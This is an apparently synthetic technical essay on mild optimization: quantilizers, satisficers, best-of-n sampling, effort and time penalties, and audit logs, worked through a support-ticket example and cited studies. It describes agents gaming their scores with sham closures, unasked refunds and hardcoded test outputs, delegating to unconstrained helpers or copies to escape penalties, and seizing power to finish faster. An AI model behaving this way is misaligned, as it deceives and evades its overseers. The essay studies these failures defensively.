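The first-found rule with independent draws returns an acceptable option x with probability P(x)/α, so it behaves like a quantilizer with q = α. But under the first-found rule the designer fixes the threshold, so α shrinks as the task gets harder, and the agent becomes more like a maximizer even though no one has changed a setting. Fixing q instead limits how selective the agent can become, but the agent may then return an option that isn't good enough.

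### The bound, and why quantilizing makes the best use of it

No option is more than 1/q times as likely under a quantilizer as under its base distribution. The factor is exactly 1/q for options above the cut-off and 0 for options below it. If the options above the cut-off have total base probability S, they take up S/q of the quantilizer's probability. The option b at the cut-off gets the rest, which is 1 − S/q = (q − S)/q. Since the cut-off falls within b, q − S is no larger than b's base probability P(b), so b gets at most P(b)/q.

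Adding up over the options in any set H shows that the quantilizer picks from H with probability at most P(H)/q. If we weight each option by the harm it does, which is never negative, the same reasoning shows that the average harm is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the case of q = 0.1, where relying on the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as relying on the base distribution. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or can measure it. If one staff plan in a million would be a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a disastrous plan on each draw.

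An agent can stay within this bound without knowing the base distribution, as long as it can sample from it. It draws n proposals, ranks them and picks one of the best m at random. An option x appears nP(x) times on average in the sample, and each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so the option's probability is at most (n/m)P(x). Picking at random among the best 10 of 100 proposals therefore makes any option at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The limit rises to 100 times if the agent takes the single best of 100, which is a common way of using language models.

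Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score when a designer requires that no option become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer raises the probability of the best option to this limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other strategy within the limit leaves some probability on a lower-ranked option that it could move to a higher-ranked one. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* gives much the same explanation.

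The limit matters because the score may leave out some harm. Suppose people know only that this harm is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. In the worst case, all of it falls on the option whose probability the agent has multiplied most, and a quantilizer's average harm is then k/q. The best guarantee for the score minus the hidden harm therefore comes from a quantilizer with q chosen to maximize the expected score minus k/q.

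In the ticket example, with the hidden cost measured in confirmed solutions, the best settings are as follows.

| Average hidden cost of staff's plans (k) | Best q | Chance of refunds | Guaranteed score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.6% | 90.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.8% | 92.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% | 94.0 |

The answer is very sensitive to k, and k has to include rare disasters. If an unauthorized refund does as much harm as 100 confirmed solutions do good, such refunds alone add 1% of 100, or 1, to k. A designer who sets k to 0.01 because staff's work generally looks fine will get an agent that issues refunds every time, with a true result of −5 instead of the predicted 94.

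### When the hidden part can be good as well as bad

Taylor's guarantee assumes that what the score leaves out can only make things worse. Carey drops this assumption. He splits true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. The demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution, are adequate if the average of I over them is at least −k.

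If I is never more than c, the quantilizer still has a guarantee. In that case c − I is never negative and averages at most c + k over the demonstrations, so it averages at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer. The implicit loss is then at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, this bound is 10 if c = 0 but 100 if c = 10, so even modest hidden benefits weaken the guarantee considerably.

If I has a lower limit but no upper one, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. The demonstrations may look adequate only because one option has an enormous hidden benefit, and the quantilizer may discard that option. Suppose staff's drafts under plan C sometimes reveal a dangerous product defect. At q = 0.5, the agent never uses C, and its remaining plans could all be as bad as the lower limit allows. Carey proved that when I has only a lower limit, either pure imitation or pure optimization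 gives the best guarantee. If I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

He also warned against the common substitute of picking the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. When the range of actions is continuous, any particular action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so even good demonstrations don't limit how bad the chosen action can be.

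Carey tested quantilizers on three small control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley, but the explicit reward was how far right it was. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward, but the explicit reward was how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game score, but the true measure penalized a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. Carey had between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task. To make each quantilizer, he trained a neural network to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations.

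On all three tasks, the optimizer exploited the explicit reward and did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory offered a guarantee only for Video Pinball. Carey noted that the theoretical bound needn't hold for his networks, because they had only samples of the demonstrations and reproduced the intended distribution imperfectly.

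### Choosing q, and when no q works

Armstrong used a proxy score and a hidden cost to sketch several ways a quantilizer can fail. If q is too large, the agent draws too many mediocre options. If q is too small, every option left in the top fraction has a high cost. Sometimes a high score is possible only at a high cost, so no value of q helps and the designer needs a different score.

Armstrong also considered drawing from all options whose score is within some percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre options but is more likely to leave only costly ones. In the ticket example, only the refunds come within 2% of the highest number of confirmations, while A and B also come within 5%. Armstrong thought the variant could work if the designer caps the score and ensures there is a safe way to reach the cap. For an agent that has to make one paperclip, this could mean leaving steel and simple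 tools within its reach. If there is one safe plan, there are probably many similar ones.

A formal result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the idea of a useful middle range. An agent that maximizes an imperfect score causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough, unless people have specified the score in astronomical detail. But with any amount of detail, some score improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law". But a designer may not be able to find the right limit by experiment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the ticket example, average confirmations keep rising until q = 0.01, where the agent only issues refunds.

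Jobst Heitzig, a researcher who designs agents that aim for a set level of success instead of a maximum, objected that unsafe ways of reaching a goal may be too common for random choice to avoid them. The risk depends on how common they are among the plans that succeed. Suppose a company sets a target that only 1% of its staff's plans would reach, and half of those plans reach it by falsifying records. Only 0.5% of plans in the base distribution then involve falsification, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will falsify records half the time. This is 100 times as often as staff do, the largest increase the bound allows.

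Heitzig suggests instead that the agent choose, from the plans that meet the threshold, one that is safe by some explicit criterion. He doubted that Turner's counting argument applies to such agents. The 2022 theorem covers any agent that decides by expected utility alone. It doesn't cover an agent that also uses a safety criterion based on something else, such as how much power a plan would give the agent, though this approach depends on choosing a good criterion.

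Turner and Tadepalli's published result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, so it also doesn't cover one taken from human behaviour. The designer still has to decide whether the distribution is over single actions or whole plans. This matters because the 1/q bound applies to one draw, and the bounds multiply if the agent draws a new action at every step.

### The cost in performance

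A reference entry titled *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, calls quantilization more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is also sceptical. It discusses quantilizers together with satisficers, which it defines as agents that take the first action above a threshold, and accepts the intuition that exploiting a faulty reward takes more optimization than doing the task properly. But it expects these designs to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict the agent's planning and execution everywhere, not only where there is danger, and it concludes that they probably won't be cost-effective. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a measured result, and the same document notes that most methods for limiting optimization had not been tried in frontier systems.

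The size of the loss depends on the task. In the ticket example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets 92.5 confirmations on average against the maximizer's 95, and the maximizer gets its extra 2.5 by giving away money. When people already know how to do a job well, good plans are common in the base distribution and the agent gives up little. The loss is greatest when only an unusual plan will work. If one human proposal in a million would lead to a new drug, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds such a proposal at most once in 100,000 draws, because the limit of ten times the base probability applies to discoveries as well as disasters.

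## Drawing more than once

The limit of 1/q applies to a single draw, but an agent seldom draws only once. It may draw again to replace a proposal that failed the acceptance test, to handle a new task, to compare several candidates, or to carry out the next step of its plan. People call all of these resampling, but they change the risk by very different amounts.

### Drawing again after a rejection

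If the agent draws again only when the acceptance test rejects a proposal, the odds among acceptable options stay the same, as under the first-found rule. With uniform draws and Test 2, the chance of refunds therefore stays at 1/4, however often D or F comes up first.

This holds only if the test is the sole reason for drawing again. Suppose a manager looks at each accepted plan and asks for another draw if the plan is expected to get fewer than 93 confirmations. That removes A and C, and the chance of refunds rises from 25% to 50%. Even if she redraws only once and accepts whatever comes next, the chance rises to 37.5%. She has in effect raised the threshold, but the change doesn't appear in the agent's settings.

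Sometimes a manager has a good reason to reject the option drawn. If she has a good reason to reject the refund plan, the acceptance test is missing a requirement. She should add that requirement, apply the revised test to every option and draw again from those that pass.

Capping the number of draws gives some protection when the test is hard to pass. With the generator that imitates staff and a threshold of 98 closed tickets, an agent without a cap always chooses the sham or the refunds. If it stops after ten draws, it carries out one of them 18% of the time and otherwise reports that it found nothing. In general, an agent that makes at most n draws chooses from a harmful set H with probability at most nP(H), because at least one draw has to land in H.

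### Drawing for each new task

If the agent draws a fresh plan for each backlog, the total risk grows with each draw. If each draw has a 1/4 chance of picking the refund plan, the chance that ten independent draws include it at least once is 1 − (3/4)^10, or 94%. A risk of 1% per draw becomes 63% over 100 draws. The total risk is the same whether one copy of the agent handles ten backlogs or ten copies handle one each.

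The company could instead draw one plan and use it for all ten backlogs. The chance of any refunds is then only 25%, but refunds would affect all ten backlogs. The expected number of refunded backlogs is 2.5 either way. Copies that start from the same random seed have the same effect, since they all draw the same plan when they face the same options. A company that could absorb a few bad runs but not ten should prefer independent draws. If a single bad run would ruin it, it should prefer one shared draw, or better, a smaller risk per draw.

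### Keeping the best of several draws

In best-of-n sampling, an agent draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Typically, a language model writes n responses, and a second model, called a reward model, scores each one by predicting how good people would find it.

Best-of-n can make an option up to n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For example, refunds make up only 1% of staff's plans, but they get the most confirmations, so best-of-n picks a refund plan whenever one is among the candidates.

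| Candidates per backlog (n) | Chance of refunds in each backlog | Expected number of refunded backlogs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 63 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100 |

The 63% in the third row comes from the same arithmetic as the 63% for 100 separate tasks, but it is much worse. It is the chance that refunds happen in any given task when the agent takes the best of 100 draws, whereas the other 63% is the chance that they happen at least once across 100 tasks with one draw each.

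If the agent instead picked at random from the top tenth of the candidates, the chance of refunds would stay at 10% or less, no matter how many candidates it drew.

Best-of-n also gains less than a quantilizer for the same risk. If u is an option's percentile by score under the base distribution, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1), which reaches n at the top. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and best-of-10 therefore both multiply an option's probability by at most ten. But the quantilizer always draws from the top tenth and averages the 95th percentile, while best-of-10 falls below the top tenth 35% of the time and averages about the 91st. The advantage of best-of-10 is that it needs only ten draws.

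### When more candidates make the result worse

Extra candidates help as long as higher scores go with better responses, but they start to hurt when the highest scores are misleading. For example, a response's true value might equal its percentile by score, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of responses are worthless.

| Candidates (n) | Average percentile by score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
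| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Drawing four candidates works best here. With 50, at least one comes from the worthless 5% about 92% of the time, and the agent then picks a worthless one. The best quantilizer for this case has q = 0.31 and averages 0.69.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built a similar case from real model outputs. They had a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, write 60,000 responses to one prompt and scored them with a reward model. They set the true score equal to the reward model's score for most responses, but for the highest-scoring ones they made the true score fall as the reward model's score rose. As n increased, the true score of the best-of-n response rose and then fell.

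They compared this with a softer rule that picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. When the scores were misleading only in the top 5%, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ produced about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

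In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with 44 million parameters on preferences generated by a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as true. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When raising n in best-of-n eventually lowered the true score, choosing a smaller n or a suitable λ avoided the loss. When a small model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's, the best policy was to ignore them and take an ordinary draw.

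*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the decline on questions with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the public reward model OASST chose one. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

| Questions | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Accuracy at n = 512 with score and caution combined | Accuracy at n = 512 with caution alone |
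|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last two columns show results for a remedy that Yu and colleagues call caution. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer probably differs from those on which the reward model is reliable, so the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. With caution alone, the system ignores the reward score and picks the answer with the smallest prediction error.

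The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, and on the other two sets the system did better using caution alone than combining it with the reward score. On BigBench-Hard, using the reward score did more harm than good at n = 512, so even a good penalty could only partly offset the harm. A designer should test whether the score helps at all on a new kind of task before tuning how strongly to follow it.

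Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. They also proved a limit on any method of selecting from a model's outputs. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary outputs. Let C be the average factor by which the target policy, the one we want to match, makes its outputs more likely than they are under the base model. When C is at least 16, there are cases where any method falls short of the target policy by at least ¼√(Cε²). With ε² = 0.01 and C = 100, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.25, a quarter of the range if true rewards run from 0 to 1. More draws can't overcome this, because the reward model has little reliable information about outputs that the base model rarely produces.

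Their method accepts or rejects candidates so that the final choice stays close to the base distribution. Beyond a point set by one parameter, more draws no longer raise the score, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. In their experiments on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative in practice because it can also reject unusual answers that really are better.

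A designer who stays with best-of-n can use Khalaf and colleagues' procedure to calibrate n once, before deployment, on a sample of outputs with both reward-model scores and true scores. The true scores can come from a judge that would be too expensive to use every time. The procedure relies on their theorem that, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

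The theorem covers every bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses between the 60th and 80th percentiles and those above the 99th are good, and the rest are worthless. Best-of-n then returns a good response 33% of the time at n = 3, 17% at n = 15 and 63% at n = 100, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. Measuring the true reward at many values of n is safer than assuming the first peak is the only one.

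### Drawing at every step of a plan

An agent's preferences can compound if it draws a new action at each step. Suppose a task has six steps, and at each step staff skip a safety check 10% of the time, independently of what they did before. Skipping saves time, so it gets the highest score. Skipping one check does little harm because the others catch most mistakes, but skipping all six, which staff do in one task in a million, is disastrous.

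A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws each action from the top tenth of what staff would do. Here the top tenth consists entirely of skipping, so the agent skips all six checks every time. It is only ten times as likely as staff to skip at each step, but over six steps the factors multiply to a million. MIRI had warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

If the agent draws a complete six-step plan instead, q = 0.1 keeps the chance of skipping all the checks to at most one in 100,000. An agent that has to draw step by step can still limit the rise in any whole plan's probability to a factor of ten by using a larger q at each step. For six steps, q has to be 0.1^(1/6), or about 0.68. For 100 steps it has to be about 0.98, which is almost plain imitation.

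Drawing at every step looks more effective only because it allows a larger total factor. Suppose that at each of six steps, staff make the better of two choices half the time. With q = 0.5 at every step, the agent makes the better choice all six times. With q = 0.5 over whole plans, it makes the better choice 3.9 times on average, compared with 3 for staff. To make it all six times, a quantilizer over whole plans needs q = 1/64. Its limit is then 64, the same as the product of the six factors of two from drawing at every step.

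Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Kosoy assumes that each state has a fixed, unknown penalty that is never negative, and that the hidden cost is the sum of these penalties, with later penalties discounted in the same way as later rewards. Kosoy also assumes that the average penalty under the reference policy, such as what staff do, is at most 1.

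Let Z(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and Z₀(s) the corresponding share for staff. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. Kosoy's agent therefore chooses the policy with the highest value of

average reward − η · max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s),

where η is the weight the designer gives to hidden costs.

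This ratio need not grow with the number of steps. In the example with safety checks, suppose the state records only whether the agent has just skipped a check. Staff have just skipped one 10% of the time and the step-by-step quantilizer 100% of the time, so the ratio is ten however long the task lasts. If each skipped check does separate damage, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much damage as staff.

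If the damage comes only from skipping all six, it depends on the history and not just on the current state, so Kosoy's assumption fails. The designer can fix this by adding the number of checks skipped so far to the state. The state "six skipped" then has a ratio of a million, and the agent will avoid it unless η is tiny. But each such addition increases the number of states, and the designer has to know which parts of the history might matter.

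The policy itself is fairly easy to compute if the list of states is manageable and the transition probabilities are known. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* uses a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. For each state and action, the program finds the share of time the agent should spend in that state taking that action. It keeps these shares consistent with the transition probabilities and rules out any state that the reference policy never visits. In each state, the agent then draws an action with probabilities proportional to that state's shares.

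### A budget for the whole deployment

A designer can combine these factors into one bound on the risk of disaster. Let p be the probability that a complete plan drawn from the base distribution would be a disaster. Let F be the largest factor by which the agent's procedure can raise a plan's probability, and T the number of tasks across all copies of the agent. The chance of at least one disaster is then at most T × F × p, whether or not the draws are independent.

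If p is one in a million and the company accepts a total risk of 1%, T × F can be at most 10,000.

| Procedure for each task | F | Tasks within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out one plan from the base distribution | 1 | 10,000 |
| Quantilize over whole plans with q = 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Take the best of 100 whole plans | 100 | 100 |
| Quantilize at each of four steps with q = 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 |
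| Take the best of ten actions at each of six steps | 1,000,000 | 0 |

For an agent that draws again after rejections, F is at most 1/α, where α is the share of proposals that pass, and also at most the cap on draws. A cap of ten keeps F at ten or below even when almost nothing passes. The designer should fix the cap, along with n or q, before deployment, because operators who can raise the cap for difficult tasks will raise F where good plans are rarest.

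The least certain number in the budget is p. To show with 95% confidence that p is no more than one in a million, the company would need a record of about three million staff plans without a disaster. Few companies have such a record, so p will usually be a judgement, and it should be pessimistic. When the agent has used up its budget, it should stop until someone has reviewed the evidence for p. Restarting the software or launching another copy must not reset the count.

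The agent should draw from whole plans wherever it can forecast their results well enough. If later steps depend on how customers reply, a plan can include instructions for each likely reply. An unforeseen event may still force a new draw partway through a plan, and the budget should count that draw as another factor for the task.

The company also has to control the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. With the same seed and the same options, the agent makes the same choice, so an auditor can repeat the draw. But anyone who tries several seeds and keeps the result they like best is doing best-of-n. With four acceptable plans, trying 16 seeds gives a 99% chance of getting any particular one at least once. The company should fix the seed for each task before anyone sees the proposals, for instance by computing it from the task number and a secret value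 that neither the agent nor its operators can see or change.

### Log entries that reveal a breach

The agent should write the seed, every test result and the text of every candidate to a log that neither it nor its operators can edit. The text is necessary because a language model doesn't always produce the same output from the same seed.

| Log entry | Likely breach |
|---|---|
| A new draw for a task that already has an accepted plan | Someone disliked the result |
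| Two task numbers with the same request, only the later one carried out | Someone restarted the task to get another draw |
| Gaps in the numbering of candidates | Someone removed candidates |
| A seed with a later time stamp than the candidates, or several seeds for one task | Someone tried different seeds |
| A recorded choice that differs from the one the seed produces | The agent didn't follow its selection rule |
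| New draws between the steps of a plan, with no unforeseen event | The agent is drawing step by step |

If people or software discard unwanted draws before logging begins, there may be no single suspicious entry in the log. An auditor can still look for this kind of breach in the pattern of choices. If each of 40 tasks had four acceptable plans and the agent picked uniformly at random, it should have taken the highest-scoring plan about ten times. The probability of it doing so 20 or more times is less than one in 1,000, so a count that high strongly suggests that a person or some part of the system has been selecting by score.

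## Choosing the option with the least effort

A random draw ignores how much work an option needs, so the agent may spend an hour on a job it could have done in half the time. Under the least-effort rule, the agent takes the acceptable option that needs the least work. This may also make it less likely to do anything drastic, depending on whose work the designer counts.

### Three kinds of effort

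An agent spends search effort on finding and testing options and execution effort on carrying one out. That option may then create downstream effort, which is work for other people and machines.

The minutes in the ticket example cover only execution effort. To add downstream effort, suppose each customer without a confirmed solution writes again and takes five minutes of staff time, staff need one minute to send each draft, and the accounts department needs three minutes to check each refund.

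| Plan | Agent's minutes | Other people's minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Answer every ticket | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| B. Merge duplicates and answer | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| C. Draft answers for staff to send | 30 | 141 | 171 |
| D. Mark everything closed without answering | 1 | 500 | 501 |
| E. Refund every customer unasked and close | 2 | 322 | 324 |

If the company counts only the agent's minutes, the rule picks D under Test 1 and E under Test 2. If it counts everyone's minutes, the rule picks B under both tests.

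This result is fragile. If the accounts department spent less than about 32 seconds on each refund, E would again take the least time, because the total includes only minutes, not money. The result also depends on when the company decides to stop counting. If it stops before any customer has written again or anyone has checked a refund, D and E take the least time, as before.

The agent has to test every option to find the plan that takes the least effort to carry out, whereas under the first-found rule it can stop at the first acceptable one. If each test takes five minutes, testing all six plans instead of one adds 25 minutes, which is most of the 30 minutes the agent would save by following plan C instead of plan A.

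### How a tie-break brings optimization back

Let e(x) be the effort that option x needs. The least-effort rule is then

minimize e(x), subject to u(x) ≥ t.

Let w(x) be −e(x) if x passes the acceptance test and minus infinity if it fails. An agent that follows the least-effort rule always takes the option with the highest w, so it is a maximizer of w. It therefore pushes e to an extreme, even though the threshold stops it from doing the same to u.

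The same argument applies to any secondary criterion that ranks the acceptable options, whether it measures money, words or impact. A designer who chose satisficing because they distrusted extreme values of u now has to trust extreme values of the secondary criterion.

In the ticket example, this leads to the same two plans as maximizing u. Changing the threshold doesn't help here either, because E is quicker than every honest plan and meets any threshold that one of them meets.

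The pressure grows with the number of options the agent compares. With the generator that imitates staff, refunds make up 1.2% of the proposals that pass Test 2. The table shows how often each rule leads to refunds.

| Accepted proposals compared | Refunds under a random pick | Refunds under least effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | almost 100% |

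The last column is best-of-n sampling with effort as the score. If a company buys more computing power for its agent, the agent moves down the table even though the rule, the test and the generator stay the same.

### Errors in the effort estimates

Even when every acceptable option is honest, the rule favours options whose effort the agent has underestimated, an instance of the optimizer's curse. Suppose every plan really takes 60 minutes and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. On average, the lowest estimate is about 1.5s too low with ten plans, 2.5s with 100 and 3.2s with 1,000. If s is ten minutes, the chosen plan appears to take about 45 minutes with ten plans and 28 with 1,000, but it really takes 60. A random choice avoids this bias because its estimate averages 60 minutes.

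The rule also favours plans whose effort is hard to estimate, much as the acceptance test favours options that are hard to judge. Suppose ten plans would each take an hour, and the agent's estimates are typically off by five minutes for the five familiar plans and by 20 minutes for the five novel ones. The agent will pick a novel plan about 90% of the time. It gains nothing by this and ends up carrying out the plans that people understand least.

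### Cheap ways to pass, and uncounted helpers

An agent that minimizes effort will take any shortcut it finds to pass the acceptance test, even if it has no tendency to cheat. Honest work is one way to pass, so the easiest way to pass never takes more effort than the easiest honest way, and it takes less whenever a shortcut exists. For example, coding agents sometimes write the expected output into a program instead of solving the task.

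Delegation is a different kind of shortcut. In a seventh plan for the tickets, the agent spends half a minute telling a second agent to satisfy the customers by whatever means it can. If the company expects this to work, the plan passes both tests and takes less of the agent's own time than even D. But the second agent may work for days, and it may not have a threshold or a least-effort rule of its own.

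The obvious fix is to count the helper's work too, but it is hard to say where to stop counting. Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) discusses this problem for penalties on thinking, where the agent should be responsible for thinking it delegates or passes to a successor, but not for all the thinking that humans do in future. In the ticket example, the agent causes work for the staff who send drafts under plan C and, in a sense, for a customer who reads an answer.

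*On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019), a blog post about adding penalties to an AI's goal, considers more exotic ways an agent might avoid them. An agent penalised for computation might move its work to a process that the definition doesn't count as computation. One penalised for using energy might invent a computer that uses almost none. The post argues that inventing such things would itself take a lot of computation and energy, which would still be penalised. An agent that has a small goal and discounts the future heavily would therefore gain little by trying.

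This is a fair defence of penalties against escapes that need new technology, and it suits a satisficer's limited goal. It fails against ordinary delegation, because a helper that already exists takes almost no effort to call.

Another advantage of a penalty, according to the post, is that the agent does nothing if the penalty is too heavy. An agent following the least-effort rule must instead meet the threshold however much effort that takes. If the only acceptable plan would take a million hours, the agent chooses it. A designer can prevent this by adding a maximum effort to the acceptance test, so that the agent reports failure when every plan that meets the threshold would exceed that maximum.

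### Penalizing elapsed time

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed charging an agent for time on the clock instead of for its own work. The agent has a bounded utility U, which depends on the state of the world at a single time T. The agent chooses T along with its plan and maximizes

U(T) − λT,

where λ is a penalty rate set by the designer. Since U can't rise forever, the agent eventually gains less from another hour than the hour costs, and it stops. It never continues beyond (U_max − U_min)/λ. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, the limit is 100 hours.

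Linsefors preferred this to a fixed deadline because designers don't know in advance when further work will stop being worthwhile. Physical time also covers both thinking and acting, and the agent can't hide it by delegating, because a job that takes a helper ten hours still takes ten hours of physical time.

But several helpers can work at once, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to recruit them. Suppose U(T) = 1 − e^(−T/10) when the agent works alone for T hours, and ten helpers would make everything go ten times as fast.

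| | Time when it stops | Utility reached | Utility minus penalty | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23 hours | 0.90 | 0.67 | 23 |
| Ten helpers | 4.6 hours | 0.99 | 0.94 | 46 |

With helpers, twice as much work gets done, and the agent's score rises from 0.67 to 0.94. Readers of the proposal gave a more dramatic example. An agent that needs a widget could order the parts and wait a few weeks, or it could seize nuclear weapons and threaten the world until everyone at the factory worked without rest. The second plan is faster and receives a smaller penalty.

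The agent's behavior after time T is another difficulty. Linsefors noted that if the agent is never quite sure T has arrived, it will keep acting on the ever less likely possibility that it hasn't, and will behave more and more strangely. One remedy is to add a reward for the probability that the agent is off at T. It would count as off if a person at the start, shown the world at T, would agree that the agent and all its helpers and successors were off. Linsefors also suggested adding the condition that the world is no worse and in no greater danger than before. A reader objected that a world can look fine at T and still contain something that causes harm later.

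Another reader asked whether the agent still searches for the single best combination of plan and time, which would not be mild at all. It does, for the reason given above about w. Linsefors said that the penalty mainly stops the agent from pushing an imperfect goal too hard and does little about side effects that nobody has specified.

The ticket example shows that an effort penalty can do little when the bad plan is also quick. Let each plan's score be its number of confirmations minus λ times its minutes of effort, and let doing nothing score zero. Plan E has more confirmations than any other plan and takes only two minutes, so it scores highest for every λ below 47.5. Above that, the agent does nothing, so no value of λ makes it choose an honest plan.

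### Charging for thinking

Kinniment's proposal counts the agent's own deliberation as effort. It concerns embedded agents, whose thinking is a physical process inside the world they act on. Such an agent can have a goal that refers to its own thinking, and if thinking takes a lot of effort, the agent has a reason to stop searching before it finds the best option.

A small model shows how this leads to a threshold. The agent draws options one at a time, each with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and pays c per draw. If its best option so far is worth u, the next draw beats it with probability 1 − u and, when it does, improves on it by (1 − u)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − u)²/2, and the agent should stop once this is less than c, which happens when

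u > 1 − √(2c).

| Cost per draw (c) | Value at which the agent stops | Average number of draws | Average value of the option taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

This agent maximizes its total utility, including a penalty for the effort of thinking, and does this best by taking the first option above a threshold. A penalty for searching therefore leads to the first-found rule, while a penalty for carrying out the plan leads the agent to search for the plan that takes the least effort to execute. The two penalties have opposite effects on how hard the agent optimizes. Kinniment doubted that designers could separate them in practice, because a general penalty for computing covers both and would also favour plans that are simple and quick to execute.

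A reader pointed out that the delegation problem also arises here. The agent wants only its own thinking to be efficient, so it could build a copy of itself without the constraint. Kinniment replied that even a poor measure of effort might partly protect against this. At the start, the agent is still penalized for effort, so it takes one of the first good-enough actions it finds. If most of those are harmless, it will probably not find a way to escape the penalty, even though escaping would score extremely well.

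The protection weakens with time. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping at each step, it has a 95% chance of escaping within 3,000 steps. To keep the total chance at 1%, the chance per step would have to be about one in 300,000. Kinniment acknowledged this and added that a partial escape reduces the effort of thinking, so the agent searches harder and becomes more likely to escape further. The agent could therefore switch suddenly from mild behaviour to full maximizing. Kinniment didn't expect a straightforward version to work in real agents, but considered the general direction worth exploring.

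The least-effort rule doesn't provide even this temporary protection. The agent must compare all the acceptable options, so if one of them uses a helper whose effort isn't counted, the agent finds it at the first step.

### Choosing the shortest answer from a language model

Developers already use a version of the least-effort rule with reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of thinking before they answer. Each token (a word or piece of a word) costs money and takes time to generate, so developers have a reason to prefer short chains.

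Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, tested whether shorter thinking chains are also more accurate. They had four open models answer each question 20 times, then compared the answers from the shortest chain, the longest chain and a randomly chosen chain. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

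| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On average, the shortest chain took less computation and was more often correct. There were small exceptions, such as R1-670B on science questions, where the shortest chain scored 75.8% and a random one 76.2%. Correct chains also contained fewer words like "wait" and "however", which Hassid and colleagues took as signs that the model was backtracking.

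This experiment had no acceptance test. Hassid and colleagues chose by length alone, so length served as evidence that an answer was correct. They also chose among chains that the models had already written, so the choice couldn't influence how the models wrote.

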